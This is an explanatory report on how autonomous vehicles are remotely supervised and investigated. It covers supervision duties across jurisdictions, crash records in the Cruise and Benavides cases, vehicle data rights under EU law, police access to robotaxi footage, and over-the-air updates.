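Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services with a permit since April 2023. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who is either in the vehicle or at remote monitoring equipment. A remote supervisor must keep checking that the equipment works and end the automated drive immediately if it doesn't. This duty is more continuous than Germany's, but checking that a camera feed works is much easier than watching every street for hazards.

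Guidance that China's Ministry of Transport issued in 2023 lets fully automated taxis use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government agrees. It requires at least one officer for every three vehicles, the same ratio as in the March version of California's SB 1246. A minimum ratio makes more people available in an emergency, but it doesn't ensure that any of them is watching the vehicle that needs help.

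### The duties compared

The table below covers operation rather than testing. The British rows describe the permanent system expected in 2027. The liability column gives only the main rule; a manufacturer may also be liable for a defective product.

| Rules | Who must oversee | Continuously? | What they may do | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, remote assistance | Company, through its remote assistants | No | Advise the ADS; stop the car | Probably the company; courts decide how to divide fault |
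| Germany, driverless cars | Technical Supervision, whom the keeper must provide | No | Approve or specify manoeuvres; deactivate the car | Keeper without fault; supervisor for their own fault |
| Germany, remote driving | Remote driver | Yes, one vehicle at a time | Drive at up to 80 km/h | Keeper without fault; driver unless they show they were not at fault |
| Britain, user-in-charge | Nobody has to watch, but the user must respond to a takeover demand | No | Take over the driving | Insurer pays victims first; self-driving entity faces penalties |
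| Britain, no user-in-charge | Licensed operator | Not as a substitute for safe self-driving | Respond to problems during the journey | Insurer pays victims first; operator and self-driving entity face penalties for their own failures |
| EU type-approval | Remote operator only if the design relies on one | No general duty | Confirm manoeuvres; request a stop or a slow move; not drive | Depends on national law |
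| Japan, driverless services | Appointed supervisor | Must keep checking the remote monitoring equipment | End the automated drive; arrange help | Usually the vehicle's operator |
| China, 2023 taxi guidance | Remote safety officer, at least one per three cars | Ratio implies close supervision | Monitor the cars and step in when needed | Depends on other laws |

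## Can investigators find out what the car and its remote staff did?

A German supervisor is liable only for their own fault, and a British user-in-charge who claims immunity must prove that they qualify for it. Both rules are hard to apply without a record of what happened. After a crash, investigators can look for that record in two kinds of recorder in the car and in the logs on the company's servers.

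### What each record contains

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of basic data around a crash, such as speed, braking and whether the airbags went off. American rules have long set the standard at five seconds of pre-crash data, sampled twice a second. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard of 20 seconds at ten samples a second and gave manufacturers time to comply.

An event data recorder (EDR) typically saves its data when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 150 milliseconds. These triggers suit a collision between two cars but can miss one with a pedestrian, because a two-tonne car that hits a 70 kg person at 18.6 mph loses less than 1 mph from the impact itself. An EDR also stores no video, and the American standard doesn't require it to record whether a person or software was driving.

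UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires each car to have a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the driver switched the lane-keeping system on or off, when that system issued a request to take over and when an emergency manoeuvre began. These records can show whether the driver or the system was driving, but not what the system detected. The timestamps need only be accurate to within a second.

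The company's server logs can hold much more, including video, the objects the software detected, the path it planned and every message to and from remote staff. But the company usually decides what to keep and for how long, and outsiders may not know what to ask for.

### Reconstructing one remote answer

Investigators need at least five things to judge a remote intervention. The table applies them to the Austin case, in which an agent wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

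| Record | Why investigators need it | What is public about Austin |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Poor wording can cause a wrong answer | The question, but not the choices offered |
| The view | The picture may have been late, blurred or blocked | Nothing |
| The answer | It shows what the agent told the car | "No" |
| Timestamps | They show the order of events and how long the agent took | Only the order |
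| Acceptance or rejection by the ADS | It helps separate the agent's mistake from the software's | The car drove on, but any check it made is unknown |

The remote agent's view is the easiest of these to get wrong, because video stored in the car may be sharper than what reached the agent over a mobile network. The company therefore needs to save what appeared on the agent's screen, including anything the agent enlarged or rewound.

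The car's and server's clocks also have to match. Suppose the car's log shows it moving at 10.0 seconds and the server's log shows the agent answering at 10.5 seconds. If the two clocks might differ by a second, investigators can't tell whether the car waited for the answer.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. A 30-second clip at 4 megabits per second takes up 15 megabytes. Waymo provided 400,000 rides a week in February. If each ride had involved two such sessions, a number invented for illustration, the clips would have totaled 12 terabytes a week, which fits on one large hard drive. Privacy is a better reason to limit how long companies keep the clips.

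### What Cruise's records could and couldn't show

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The crash left a great deal of data, but important questions still went unanswered.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two reports Cruise commissioned. The car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and after a twentieth of a second the car began pulling over, at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact because the software detected a slipping wheel. The software had not recognised that a person was underneath.

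California law requires automated cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. A car that stored only this minimum would not have recorded the dragging, which happened after the collision.

According to Koopman, remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still moving. But the next morning, Cruise's chief operating officer relayed to colleagues a report that the car had moved before remote staff connected. If Koopman's timing is right, staff were watching for at least the last 3.8 seconds. That is very little time to understand the scene and react, but it bears on whether anyone could have shortened the dragging.

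The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired, tried to establish what staff had seen. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, relies on a Cruise employee's notes from interviews about a week after the crash. According to the notes, one remote assistant had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. The firm learned of these two assistants only after Cruise's mass layoffs in December. One declined an interview and the other didn't respond. Another agent from that night told Mathews (2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*) that nobody at Cruise had ever got in touch about the crash.

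The car sent Cruise a three-second video clip within seconds and a 14-second one within three minutes, but neither showed the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. By then, an engineer had worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had driven on with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45.

A contractor at the scene had also photographed a trail of blood. The photos were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 am, and more than 100 employees opened the database from about 5 am. Its logs show who opened it but not who looked at the photos, so investigators can't use them to establish who knew what.

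Koopman found no explanation for why the remote staff's knowledge didn't reach the incident team, which first rated the crash as minor. He recommends that remote centres keep a log of what they tell colleagues during an emergency. Such a log would cost little and would have been more reliable than interviewing people a week later.

### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Notes from a preparatory meeting show that a senior Cruise lawyer considered the car's second movement the biggest issue.

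According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, technical problems kept the part of the video showing the dragging from playing for NHTSA, and Cruise's spoken summary did not mention the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day. But its written report, also due that day, omitted the dragging, even though "post-crash details" were requested on the form. A second report on 11 October also omitted it. NHTSA's *Consent Order* dates the first report that mentioned it to 3 November.

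State regulators had less information. A Cruise employee told the California Public Utilities Commission by phone on 3 October that the car had stopped immediately, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). The commission received the full video on 19 October. Cruise employees maintain that the commission had turned down an earlier offer to see the video.

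The California DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and that Cruise had shown it video of only part of the crash. Cruise's employees said they had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review couldn't determine which video the DMV had seen, so there was no reliable record of the briefing. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

The fines came later. Cruise first offered the utilities commission $75,000. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), the judge asked why it shouldn't pay more, and suggested

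15 days without full details × $7,500 a day = $112,500.

Cruise agreed to that sum, and Claims Journal (2024) reported the final settlement in June. In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty and required Cruise to report regularly on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. In November, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which let prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms.

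The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. Losing the permit did far more damage, because General Motors had put over $10 billion into a company that could no longer run its main service.

In January 2024, the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Quinn Emanuel had reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people, but it worked for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Its report is a very good source on the sequence of events but is less reliable on motives.

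### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The parties in *Benavides v. Tesla* disputed whether the data existed. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his dropped phone. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was injured.

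The plaintiffs' lawyers accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. They said the car had sent a file to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said it didn't have the data, but the plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla then said it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

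In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $242.6 million. The verdict doesn't establish whether Tesla withheld the data deliberately.

Tesla asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, and she refused in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists Tesla's appeal as pending in the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce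 punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

### When the defendant holds the evidence

The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could justify paying a forensic expert because a woman had died and the claim was worth millions. Someone with a broken wrist probably couldn't justify the expense. If the only usable record is on the company's servers, that person has to sue to get it, and may not know before suing whether it would help.

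American courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence. But under the federal rules, a judge may tell jurors to assume the lost data was unfavourable to that party only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A company that routinely deletes records of remote sessions after 30 days, before anyone has complained, would usually avoid that instruction. Legally requiring companies to keep these records for a minimum period would therefore help more than tougher penalties for losing them.

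The EU's new product liability directive gives manufacturers a stronger reason to disclose evidence. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible case and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

Good records can also protect a company. Cruise's 14-second video showed that another driver had hit the pedestrian first and fled, which early news reports had missed.

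### Who can demand the data

| Rules | What they cover | Who holds or files the data | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 1g | Location, speed, latency, approved manoeuvres, commands sent to the car | The car's keeper | Federal Motor Transport Authority; people with a claim after a crash |
| UN Regulation 157 | When the system was on, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres | The car | Depends on national law |
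| US federal order | Crashes | The company | NHTSA; the public gets a version that may have redactions |
| California, since April 2026 | Crashes, immobilised cars, certain system failures, mileage, hard braking in tests | The company | The DMV, which can also request details of an incident |

Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act is the most useful of these for investigating remote staff. The keeper of a driverless car must store the data listed in the section whenever the Technical Supervision intervenes, and also after crashes, near-crashes, unplanned swerves and malfunctions. German law would have required a record of the Austin intervention even though nobody crashed. The federal authority can demand the data when it needs them to monitor safety, and an injured person can request data relevant to a claim directly from the keeper.

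The German list doesn't clearly include the question the car sent or the picture on the supervisor's screen, so an investigator could find out that a supervisor approved a manoeuvre, and when, without learning why it looked safe. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles partly fill this gap by requiring the vehicle to record requests to and from a remote intervention operator.

The US federal order covers only crashes. When Cruise filed its reports, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the first deadline to five days. The longer deadline could produce more complete reports, but Cruise had enough time to report the dragging, since its staff had known about it for hours when the company filed its first report. Companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before a June 2026 hearing,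 according to the California State Assembly.

### What California stopped counting

California's old disengagement reports covered only cars on testing permits, so they left out commercial robotaxi services. The 2026 rules extend most reporting to those services and require crash reports in the federal format even if the federal government ends its own requirement.

The California DMV reasonably dropped disengagement reports because they mixed routine deactivations with dangerous ones. The old count also made a company look better if its test drivers waited longer before taking over. The department replaced it with a measure companies had proposed, a count of system failures.

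Under the replacement, however, a company must report a system failure only when a malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably and a test driver takes over. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no test driver, so the company doesn't have to report its failures unless they trigger another kind of report.

Reports on immobilised cars that someone had to drive or retrieve are therefore more important for driverless fleets. The company must report how many minutes the car was stopped, what staff tried first, whether the car blocked an emergency crew and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. This is an improvement because the DMV previously learned of such stops from news reports and social media.

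The main objection is that routine remote help is not counted. Remote assistance appears in an immobilisation report only if it failed to get the car moving, so the company has nothing to report when an agent's answer gets the car going again, even if the answer was wrong. The reports could therefore look the same for a fleet that needs help every mile and one that needs it every thousand miles.

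The old reports didn't count remote help either, so California hasn't lost that information, but it passed up a good opportunity to start collecting it.

Whether the underlying logs exist matters more than a count. After a notice of noncompliance, the DMV can request video and data on the car's speed, steering and braking. The State Assembly's description of that power doesn't include records of what was on the remote worker's screen or how the worker answered. The DMV could request those records under its general power to request information, but that helps only if the company has kept them.

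### How much should the public see?

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some records confidential. Detailed logs of what an ADS detected, and the confidence level assigned to each detection, could help competitors. Companies may also be more candid with a regulator if their answers stay private. Crash videos can show people being seriously injured. Cruise's chief executive reportedly cited the woman's injuries as the reason for showing journalists only four seconds of video, but the clip also left out Cruise's own car hitting her.

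Secrecy also makes a company's account harder to check. A consulting firm known for working with defendants wrote the technical analysis of the Cruise crash, and Stanford CIS (2024) criticised the heavy redactions in the published version. Koopman still found important facts in the unredacted text, including that the car could have avoided hitting the woman if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Quinn Emanuel had emphasised that the crash would not have happened without the other driver. Both points are true, but engineers can use only Koopman's to work out what to fix.

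In the Austin case, the NTSB published the question the Waymo sent and the agent's answer without revealing how Waymo's software works. Companies could publish the same information about any serious incident, along with the times and whether the ADS accepted the answer, and give the technical logs only to investigators. Waymo and other companies refuse to disclose how often their staff intervene, but they would have a harder time arguing that a description of one incident is a trade secret.

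Regulators could also protect themselves by sharing what they receive. On the afternoon of 3 October, San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials watched the full Cruise video without technical problems and discussed the dragging with the company. Three days later, *Forbes* reported the dragging, citing a city politician. The DMV didn't get its own copy of the full video until 13 October.

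## What say do owners and passengers have over their data?

A robotaxi video can show investigators why the car stopped, who was in the back seat and who was walking past. Remote staff need to see the street to help the car, and nobody can check the guidance they gave unless the company keeps a record. But a company that stores enough video and location data could find out where a passenger worships or which clinic a pedestrian walked into.

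A private owner may want to get the car's data from the manufacturer, for example so that a cheaper garage can repair the car. A robotaxi passenger usually wants the company to collect little data and delete it soon, but may want it kept after losing a phone or being in a crash. A passer-by has no contract with the company and may not notice the camera. Robotaxis generally belong to companies, so laws that give rights to owners do little for passengers or passers-by.

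### An owner asks for her car's data

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, lets car owners request their car's data from the manufacturer or have the manufacturer send it straight to an independent garage. For example, an owner in Munich could use it to help a garage find out why her car's Level 3 feature keeps switching itself off on the motorway.

Before someone buys a car, the seller should tell her what data it can generate, whether that data is stored in the car or on a server, and how to get it. Once she owns the car, she can get the data through a simple electronic request. The manufacturer must supply it without undue delay, in a machine-readable format and at no cost to her. Where relevant and technically feasible, it must do so continuously and in real time. If she wants the data sent to a garage, the manufacturer may charge the garage a reasonable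 fee, but an independent small business pays no more than the cost of supplying the data. The garage may use the data only for the purpose she agreed to and must delete it when it is no longer necessary for that purpose.

The garage must also get data as good as what the manufacturer gives its authorised dealers, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025). The guidance isn't binding, but it gives the clearest account of which data the Act covers.

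| Type of data | Examples | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Wheel speed signals, camera images, lidar point clouds, sound from microphones | Yes |
| Pre-processed | Speed, location, fault codes, brake-pad wear, trip summaries | Yes |
| Inferred or derived | Objects the software identified, predicted paths, risk assessments, driving scores | No |

Data falls outside the Act only if fairly complex processing has produced new information. Basic arithmetic isn't enough. For example, a manufacturer can't withhold a car's fuel consumption just because software calculated it from two other measurements:

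fuel consumption = fuel flow ÷ speed = 6 litres per hour ÷ 100 km per hour = 6 litres per 100 km.

The garage should therefore be able to find out when the automated feature switched off and whether a wheel sensor failed at that moment. But if the software misclassified a bridge as an obstacle, the Act wouldn't entitle the garage to know that, because object classification is derived data. The owner can get the car's camera images but not the software's interpretation of them. The available data is enough to find many mechanical faults, but not to explain why an ADS made a bad decision.

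Even the images may be unavailable to the owner, because the Act covers data that the manufacturer already has or can get without disproportionate effort, but not data that the car deletes immediately after processing. Immediate deletion protects the people in the pictures but leaves the owner with no images to request. The Commission encourages manufacturers to consider independent garages when they decide which data a car should make retrievable.

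The Act also gives access to the car's data but not to its functions. The garage could read a fault code under the Act but would need other rights to reset the system or calibrate a new sensor. Separate EU vehicle-approval rules cover some of the diagnostic information that garages need.

### When the manufacturer can refuse

A manufacturer can restrict access to data by contract if sharing it could undermine the car's legally required security and seriously harm people's health, safety or security. Data that helped someone interfere with the steering might qualify, but brake-pad data is unlikely to. A manufacturer that refuses to share data on this ground must notify the national authority.

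Trade secrets are the other main ground for withholding data. The manufacturer first has to identify which data is secret and try to agree with the garage on how to protect it, such as through a confidentiality agreement. It can withhold the secret data if they can't agree or if the garage breaks the agreement. It can also refuse outright, only in exceptional circumstances, if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. It must give its reasons in writing in each case.

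The owner can challenge a refusal in court or complain to the authority. If the manufacturer agrees, the owner can instead go to a dispute settlement body, which has 90 days to decide. The manufacturer pays all the fees if it loses, and the owner normally pays none of the manufacturer's costs. These terms are generous to the owner, but 90 days is a long wait for a repair, and the decision is binding only if both sides agreed to that in advance. Enforcement also depends on national law. Germany's parliament had adopted its implementing law by April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026).

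Manufacturers may soon find it easier to refuse to share data. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a compromise text from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. The text would drop the "exceptional circumstances" condition and require the damage to be only "likely", not "highly likely". It would also let manufacturers refuse when there is a high risk that companies in countries with weaker protection could obtain their trade secrets. In comments the Council published, Czechia objected that the changes would make the exemptions "widely applicable" and undermine the Act's main principles. The objection seems fair, because a garage has little way of checking how much a disclosure would harm a manufacturer.

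The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February and that negotiations will follow. Until then, the woman in Munich can rely on the existing rules.

### When the owner isn't the driver

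Sharing a car's data can expose whoever was driving it. For example, an employer who owns the car an employee drives could request trip summaries that show when the employee was out and location data that shows where. If the Data Act were the only law that applied, employers could easily monitor staff this way.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a manufacturer may hand over data about someone other than the requester only with a valid legal basis. Consent is one such basis, but an employee may find it hard to refuse an employer. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information. The same rules protect a family member who borrows the car and pedestrians filmed by its cameras. Drivers can also use the GDPR to request their own data, even if they don't own the car.

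The woman in Munich can avoid most of these problems by requesting only the data her garage needs. That includes fault codes and sensor readings from when the feature failed, but not a year's record of her family's journeys.

The pending amendments could change data protection too. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission had proposed a narrower definition of personal data, but the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition. Rudl reports that the Council would also let companies train AI on personal data when they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, and that people would keep a right to object. This could help a company that trains driving software on street video, but the right to object would be of little use to pedestrians who don't know they are in the video.

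### How General Motors sold its drivers' habits

In the best-known American case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused General Motors and its OnStar subsidiary in January 2025 of collecting and selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without adequate notice or consent.

According to the complaint, GM used a misleading sign-up process for OnStar, its connected-car service, and for a feature called Smart Driver. Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar* explains that the data included every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. GM allegedly sold the data to buyers including consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals. Insurers then used those files to set prices or deny people cover.

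Data like this is easy to misread. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child gets the same entry as one who brakes hard after following too closely, and a nurse who works nights looks like someone who stays out late. Drivers who don't know the file exists can't explain any of this to their insurer.

GM settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC made the order final in January 2026. GM may not disclose location and driver behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years it must also let customers access their data, opt out, and limit or disable location tracking where the technology allows, according to GRC Report's *FTC Draws a Hard Line on Connected Car Data*.

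Other manufacturers will probably take the order as a warning, but it binds only GM. The FTC objected mainly to how GM got its customers' agreement, so a company with a clearer consent form might be able to collect and sell the same data. EU law is broader. The GDPR requires a legal basis for selling personal data, and the Data Act generally bars a manufacturer from sharing even non-personal vehicle data with others except to fulfil its contract with the user.

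### California's exception and the gap in federal law

California's DMV rules for automated vehicles protect personal information, but their definition of it excludes data necessary for the vehicle's safe operation. The exclusion makes sense for live driving data, since a passenger shouldn't be able to switch off the front camera. It is harder to apply to stored data, because a company could argue that it needs last month's video to make its software safer. A picture of a passenger's face might also fall outside the definition if the company uses it to check for a seat belt. A better exclusion would cover data only while the car needs it to drive, and would require a separate reason for keeping it.

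The exception applies only to the DMV's rules. California's general privacy law still gives residents the right to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, subject to exceptions, according to Waymo's privacy policy (2026).

No general federal law appears to give American car owners comparable rights over the data their cars send to manufacturers. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a crash recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee, but it doesn't cover data on the manufacturer's servers. The REPAIR Act, reintroduced in the House in 2025, would require manufacturers to give owners and independent garages access to repair data. It is unclear how far the bill has progressed. Massachusetts has its own law on repair access. The AV Safety Data Act would provide more information to NHTSA, not to owners.

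### What police can get from a robotaxi

Police in the United States usually get robotaxi footage with a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause. Criminal Legal News' *Driverless Vehicles Are Newest Mass Surveillance Tool* says police typically need a warrant in Arizona, one of Waymo's main markets. But it cites a 2022 analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which found that few states had specific laws on police access to automated vehicle data.

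Without such laws, passengers' privacy depends partly on how courts treat information that people voluntarily give to a company. American courts have often held that people lose constitutional protection for that information, but the principle is contested. It fits robotaxi passengers poorly because they have little choice about what the car collects. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a long record of a person's phone locations, so passengers can reasonably argue that their trip histories deserve protection too.

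According to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company will challenge, limit or reject requests for footage made without valid legal process, such as a warrant or court order. But in its written policy, Waymo reserves the right to disclose personal information to comply with a "governmental request", or to protect the company, its customers or others. The company can also call the police without being served a warrant, which is how the San Mateo case began.

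Robotaxi footage has helped police in some cases but not in others. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published a Waymo video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and asked the public to help identify the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. In San Mateo, police were waiting for video from inside a robotaxi before deciding whether to charge two teenagers, FindLaw reports.

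In San Francisco, a burglar took a Waymo to a yoga studio, stole some men's shorts and left in the same car. Police served a warrant on Waymo in April 2026, but the company had already deleted the cabin video and blurred the faces in the outside video. The passenger's account didn't lead to a suspect either, according to Carscoops' *A Thief's Getaway Waymo Had 29 Cameras Watching* (2026). Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi* quotes the *San Francisco Chronicle* as saying that police sometimes get warrants to tow vehicles that may have recorded a crime, to preserve the video.

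No one has published a count of requests for Waymo footage. Google reported in its transparency report that it received nearly 290,000 government requests worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of them. But Neuman explains that this total covers all of Google's platforms, including Waymo, so it doesn't show how many requests were for robotaxi video. Waymo could publish its own figures, including how often it refused, without revealing anything about an investigation.

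### When does a fleet become a network of roaming cameras?

The case for police access is strongest when a particular car probably recorded a serious crime. In the Los Angeles crash, the footage could help identify a driver who had left an injured person in the road. The police needed one short clip, and a witness with a dashboard camera could have given them much the same evidence.

Some requests are much wider, such as an Arizona warrant covering video from any Waymo van that had been within an area bounded by four roads. Voice Media Group, which reported the warrant, compares the company's vehicles to "a traveling fleet of surveillance cameras". As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 robotaxis pass through an area in an hour and each films 300 people. Police looking for one suspect would receive 6,000 images of people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong. The number of uninvolved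 people filmed grows with the size of the fleet, the area and the length of time the warrant covers.

Robotaxis, like fixed security cameras, record innocent people. Residents can learn where fixed cameras are and may be able to avoid them, but a robotaxi can turn up outside a home, a clinic or a protest. During the 2025 immigration protests in Los Angeles, demonstrators vandalised Waymos, apparently because they feared police could use the video. Neuman found no evidence that police had done so. People may still stay away from a protest if they believe someone is recording it for the police, even if no one is.

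The benefit seems large enough to justify access to footage of a specific serious crime, with a warrant that limits the time and place, but it doesn't justify keeping all footage in case the police later want it. Routine blurring is a good compromise for outside cameras because it hides faces but should still let police trace a car in a hit-and-run. It makes some crimes harder to solve, as the yoga studio burglary shows, but losing a suspect in a theft of shorts is less serious than storing the faces of everyone on the street.

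Passers-by can do little to check what a company has recorded. In the UK, people can use a Waymo form to request footage of themselves from the cars' outside cameras, or to ask the company to erase it. Anyone requesting access must give the precise location, date and time, and gets about 30 seconds of blurred video. This works for someone who saw the car and noted the time, but it would be much harder for someone who only suspects that robotaxis regularly film their front door.

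### Can a passenger really consent?

Waymo records video inside its cars during trips, but it records sound only during calls with support staff or when a passenger switches on the microphones. An older Waymo help page, *Cameras inside the car*, says the company may use the cameras to check that the car is clean, find lost items, help in an emergency, enforce its rules and improve its products. The privacy policy sets no fixed time for deleting the video and says only that Waymo keeps personal information no longer than "reasonably necessary" for its purposes.

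A passenger who refuses to be recorded can't take the ride. Where they could take a bus or an ordinary taxi instead, their agreement has some meaning, but it is weak evidence of what they think of each use of the video. Someone may be happy for remote staff to check whether they have collapsed, but object to engineers watching them a month later.

Many passengers may not think about the cameras. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Neuman that being in a car without another person "makes you think it's private". Alessandro Acquisti of MIT doubts that passengers learn everything about how a company will use their data. The person who booked the car has had a chance to read the policy, but a friend riding along may never have opened the app.

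The security expert Bruce Schneier compares the cameras inside robotaxis to a taxi driver glancing in the rear-view mirror, and thinks some supervision makes sense because passengers may damage the car. That is a good argument for letting someone watch, but a weaker one for keeping the video, since a driver's glance doesn't leave a recording that police or engineers can study later. Many rideshare cars also record their passengers, though, so robotaxis aren't unusual in this respect.

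Trip data can reveal as much as video, and sometimes the person who pays for the ride can see that data. When an employer pays, Waymo may tell the employer who rode, when, and where the trip started and ended. Parents with a linked teen account may be able to follow the trip live. Live tracking can reassure a parent, but a 17-year-old visiting a doctor may have good reason to want privacy.

Using data for advertising is easier to separate from providing the ride. The Verge's *Waymo* reports that a security researcher found an unreleased policy page about training generative AI on cabin video linked to a passenger's identity. Advertising was among the possible purposes, and the page appeared to let passengers opt out. Waymo replied that it had "no plans" to use the footage for targeted ads. That is reassuring for now, but Waymo could change its plans, and the opt-out would protect only passengers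 who find it.

The EU's GDPR takes a better approach to consent, requiring that people give it freely. It is doubtful that they do if a company refuses them a ride unless they agree to data uses the ride doesn't require. A company could therefore justify necessary safety recording on another legal basis, and ask for consent only to uses that passengers can refuse and still take the ride.

Each purpose also needs a different retention period. Remote staff can check on a sleeping passenger through live video that the company doesn't store. To find a lost phone or a slashed seat, the company may need to keep video for a few days. After a crash, an emergency call or a serious complaint, it should keep the relevant clip until any investigation ends. Passengers could choose to let the company keep more video to help improve the software.

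## Can a manufacturer or a foreign state take control of a car?

EU law lets a garage read a car's fault codes, but the garage may not be able to reset the faulty system. The manufacturer may be able to rewrite that system's software overnight in every car of the same model. Over-the-air updates therefore give manufacturers more lasting power over cars than a remote driver has, although nobody uses them to steer.

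### How an update differs from a command

A live command takes effect immediately but needs a working connection. For example, a Tesla employee in an office can unlock a robotaxi's doors by sending the car a message. If the connection fails, the employee cannot send any more commands.

An update takes longer than a live command. Engineers write the new software and sign it with a cryptographic key. The car downloads the software, checks the signature to confirm who sent it, usually waits until it is parked, then installs the software and restarts. Cutting the car off from the network stops live commands, but the car keeps running any update it has already installed.

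A software update can change how hard a car brakes, limit how far its battery charges or remove a function. If a function is already in the car, the manufacturer can switch it on or off with a short message, without installing new software.

A manufacturer needs a system that sends a remote operator's commands to a car's steering to drive it live, as Tesla has for its robotaxis. But a computer can already steer and brake every car with an ADS, so a software update could in principle add remote driving to a car sold without it.

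### What owners gain and lose

In February 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because a test version of its FSD software let them roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs. Tesla switched the function off remotely with a software update, and owners had no option to keep it.

That recall is hard to object to, since the law requires drivers to stop. It also illustrates the best argument for remote updates, which is that they reach nearly every car quickly. Many owners ignore recall letters that ask them to book a repair, so their cars remain dangerous to them and to other people.

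Updates can spread mistakes just as quickly. Waymo's school bus recall corrected a fault that an earlier software release had introduced across most of its fleet. Manufacturers can limit the damage by releasing software in stages. If an update causes a dangerous fault in one car in 1,000, sending it to a million cars at once would make about 1,000 of them dangerous, while trying it on 10,000 first would affect about ten. This helps only if the fault appears before the manufacturer updates the rest.

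Owners have more reason to complain when the manufacturer uses the same power to make money. *New York vs auto-enshittification* (Doctorow, 2026) reports that, from 27 February 2027, companies in New York may not charge car owners extra for software features that run on hardware already in the car. Doctorow, a critic of the industry, cites a BMW subscription for headlights that dip automatically. As Doctorow describes it, the law deals with fees, so it wouldn't obviously stop a manufacturer from removing a feature.

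A fair rule would treat safety fixes and commercial changes differently. A manufacturer should be able to correct dangerous steering software without the owner's consent, because other road users are at risk. An owner who refuses a commercial change should still get the safety fixes, so the manufacturer shouldn't be allowed to bundle the two.

### What Ruter found in its buses

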